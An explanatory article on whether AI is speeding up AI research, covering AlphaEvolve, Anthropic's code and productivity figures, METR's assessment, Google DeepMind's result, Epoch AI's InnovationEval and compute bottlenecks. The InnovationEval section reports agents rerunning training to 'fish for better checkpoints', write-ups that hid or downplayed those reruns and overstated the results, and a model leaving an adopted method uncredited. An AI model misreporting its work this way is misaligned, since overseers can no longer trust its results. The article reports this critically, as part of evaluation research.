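Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini, Google's language model, for changes to a program, runs each version, and uses the best ones in its next prompts. In a May 2025 report, Google DeepMind described applying it to a routine that multiplies large tables of numbers, which Gemini's training does constantly. The routine cuts the tables into tiles that fit in a chip's fastest memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the tables. Engineers had written rules for choosing the size.

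AlphaEvolve's rules made the routine 23% faster on average. The engineers had kept half of the table shapes out of the search to test whether the rules would also work on those. The search took days, while this kind of tuning had taken engineers months. But Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%.

Amdahl's law explains the difference, because the routine is only a small share of the whole. If a component takes up a share f of the running time and becomes k times as fast, the total time falls by

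f × (1 − 1/k).

When k is 1.23, the part in brackets is about 0.19, so a 1% saving means the routine took up about 5% of training time. Eliminating the routine entirely would therefore have saved only about 5%.

Saving 1% of training time is still valuable when a run is very expensive, and later runs can use the same rules. But halving the training time would take 69 such savings in a row. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of the loop took months.

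### Anthropic's figures on code

Anthropic reports in its 2026 essay that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A model may write more lines than a person would for the same job, or build tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

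Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to discount such estimates. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, because of the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

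### From eight times the code to faster research

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, estimates what the eightfold figure would mean if the new code were as useful per line as the old. Suppose coding used to take up a share β of a researcher's time. A standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work gives

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β).

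If β is one half and only the amount of code changes, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

This estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. Kwa finds that it stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions. If code replaces other work badly, researchers will have moved time from coding to everything else, so AI must have made coding more than 8 times as fast to produce the observed total.

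The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and research output roughly doubles. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so when a company's researchers work 2.8 times as fast, its progress speeds up by less than that. Kwa uses an estimate in which the pace of research and development is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. On that estimate, researchers working 2.8 times as fast would make the pace about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling it would require them to work 3.5 times as fast.

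### Faster training code and a research project run by agents

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI model while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

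The gap between the 52-fold speedup here and AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup reflects differences in the starting code more than differences in the models. Experts had already tuned the Gemini routine that AlphaEvolve worked on, which left little to gain. The test is good evidence that Claude improved quickly at a task with a clear score, but the size of the speedup can't be used to predict gains in a company's real training runs.

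Another Anthropic experiment, published in April 2026, covered more of the research process. Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong training, the problem Burns and colleagues studied, and the score was again the share of the performance gap that the student recovers.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings with one another.

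If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which gave the agents something precise to optimize. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind that matters for building a successor. Small-scale results in architecture search may also fail to transfer.

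### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Tests on single tasks cannot show whether a whole company is progressing faster. METR examined that question at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

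The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The data from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate.

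The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. An estimate of 1.4 implies less than half as much extra progress as an estimate of 1.9.

METR's tentative guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to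 messier work.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. The redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

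Anthropic's estimates changed less than its public statements might suggest. In an August 2026 report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

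The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

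In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers much more than twofold if it has doubled the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training it and on how efficiently the training methods use that computing. If growth in computing keeps its old pace, growth in efficiency has to make up the whole difference. Suppose efficiency normally supplies a share s of all progress. To double the total, it must grow faster by a factor of

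1 + 1/s.

The factor is 3 if efficiency supplies half of progress and 2.5 if it supplies two-thirds.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing grows no faster than before, efficiency rises with the square root of the work, so a threefold speedup requires nine times as much work. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI and estimates 4 to 9 times as much work.

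The figure also has to rise over time, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner and researchers then need more help from AI to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that the current figure may be about 10, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

Kwa's estimate implies a smaller effect. If efficiency grows 1.8 times as fast and accounts for half to two-thirds of progress, overall progress is only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. That is close to the figure METR gets when it includes all developers' models. But Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026, and the models Anthropic's staff use have improved since then.

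### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind looked for a similar acceleration in October 2026 and reported no significant speed-up. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

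A few weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. In an interview with the *Financial Times*, he called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the company's latest advances and faster releases (reported in Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*).

The two statements may be compatible. Faridi uses the term for any technique by which AI helps improve later versions of itself. A company can rely heavily on such help and still progress at the same rate if improvements are getting harder to find. An index tracked over time is better evidence about the rate of progress than an executive's remark, but Kavukcuoglu was speaking later, and the situation may have changed.

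The results for Anthropic and Google DeepMind may both be right, because the companies use different models, organize their work differently and measure capability on different scales. Google DeepMind's result shows that a large share of AI-written code doesn't guarantee faster progress.

### Inventing a training method without help

Both companies' figures describe people and models working together, whereas InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, measures what models can do alone. Models had to invent a way to improve a language model after its main training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The standard for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

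The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one GPU for 125 days. Their goal was to beat a strong existing method, and they had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

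The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

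Newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, so Epoch AI could test whether knowing the idea was enough. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO that it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. The models therefore struggled to make the idea work even when they had it.

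InnovationEval is a hard test because it compares models with SDPO, a published success. Most failed ideas never become papers, so a typical researcher with one attempt might not match SDPO either. The test covers only one invention so far. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

The experiment that Salvaggio cites, from Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), had a similar result. The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

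This method avoids a weakness of most tests of AI research. An accompanying post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that benchmarks concentrate on narrow tasks where a program can verify success, and that real research is often not like that. But two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were grading an AI's answer to their own question, which may have made them harder to satisfy.

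These failures are consistent with METR's finding, because a company can progress much faster when people pick the questions and models do the engineering, even if most of the models' work would be wasted if they picked the questions themselves. METR also saw results from unreleased models.

### Computing power as a limit

If AI takes over more of the research, the supply of computing for experiments may become the main limit. How much this would slow progress depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more research work can make up for less computing. If σ is below 1, the two are complements and extra work soon stops helping, but if σ is above 1, they are substitutes and enough extra work can always raise output further.

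Suppose that work and computing matter equally at the start, the amount of computing stays fixed, and AI multiplies the amount of work. Research output then grows by these factors:

| Increase in research work | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

At a σ of 0.5, no amount of work can more than double the output.

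In their 2025 paper on compute bottlenecks, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can substitute for each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and assumed that companies choose the cheapest effective mix of the two. Under that assumption, if companies shift strongly toward computing as it gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the two must be good substitutes.

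Their baseline model, which uses raw computing power, gives a σ well above 1, while their other model, which uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading AI models, gives a σ close to zero. Those AI models have grown so much that a full-scale experiment has become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. Which estimate is right therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, a company with a fixed supply of chips could keep speeding up; otherwise, its chips would soon hold it back. Data on four companies over about ten years can't settle the question.

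Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's assessment rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck view, because extra research work has already roughly doubled progress without computing limiting it. But a bottleneck could still appear later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, so a company could not discover them without larger training runs.

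So far, no company has had to do its research with a fixed amount of computing. Kwa estimates that computing grows about threefold a year. If research output rises with computing to the power 0.45, as in Kwa's calculation, that growth alone multiplies output by about 1.6 each year.

### What people still choose

In most of these projects, people chose the goal and the way to score it, and models did much of the work in between:

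| Project | What people chose | What models did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training | The routine and the timing test | Wrote new rules for dividing the tables |
| Anthropic's training-code test | The starting program and the correctness checks | Rewrote, ran and timed the program |
| Weak-to-strong research | The problem and the scoring rules | Proposed and ran all the experiments |
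| InnovationEval | The type of method, the baseline and the computing budget | Everything from the first idea to the write-up |
| The study by Kirgis and colleagues | The research question | All the engineering and an attempt at an answer |

A-Evolve-Training and AIDE² divided the work similarly, with people supplying the starting code and the grading. The models did well in the first three projects, where a program could score each attempt, and badly in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where the only judge was an expert who saw the work at the end. In InnovationEval, however, the agents had a score to aim for and still did badly, so a clear score may not be enough when the task calls for a new method.

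Anthropic agrees that the main gap is in judgment, including which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It has some evidence that the gap is closing. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

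Anthropic selected only moments when researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model was tested on the same moments, though a judge model from the same family may favor suggestions like its own.

Dividing AI research and development into narrower tasks would make it easier to track changes in what AI contributes. Epoch AI has listed more than 60 such tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings could show whether models are taking over the choice of experiments or only getting faster at running them.

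People also still do most of the checking of results. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change, and calculates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. In InnovationEval, people had to go through the experiments themselves to discover that the reported gains were mostly luck. A company that let such agents choose its next training method would need people to check every claim this way, or risk building its next model on improvements that did not exist.
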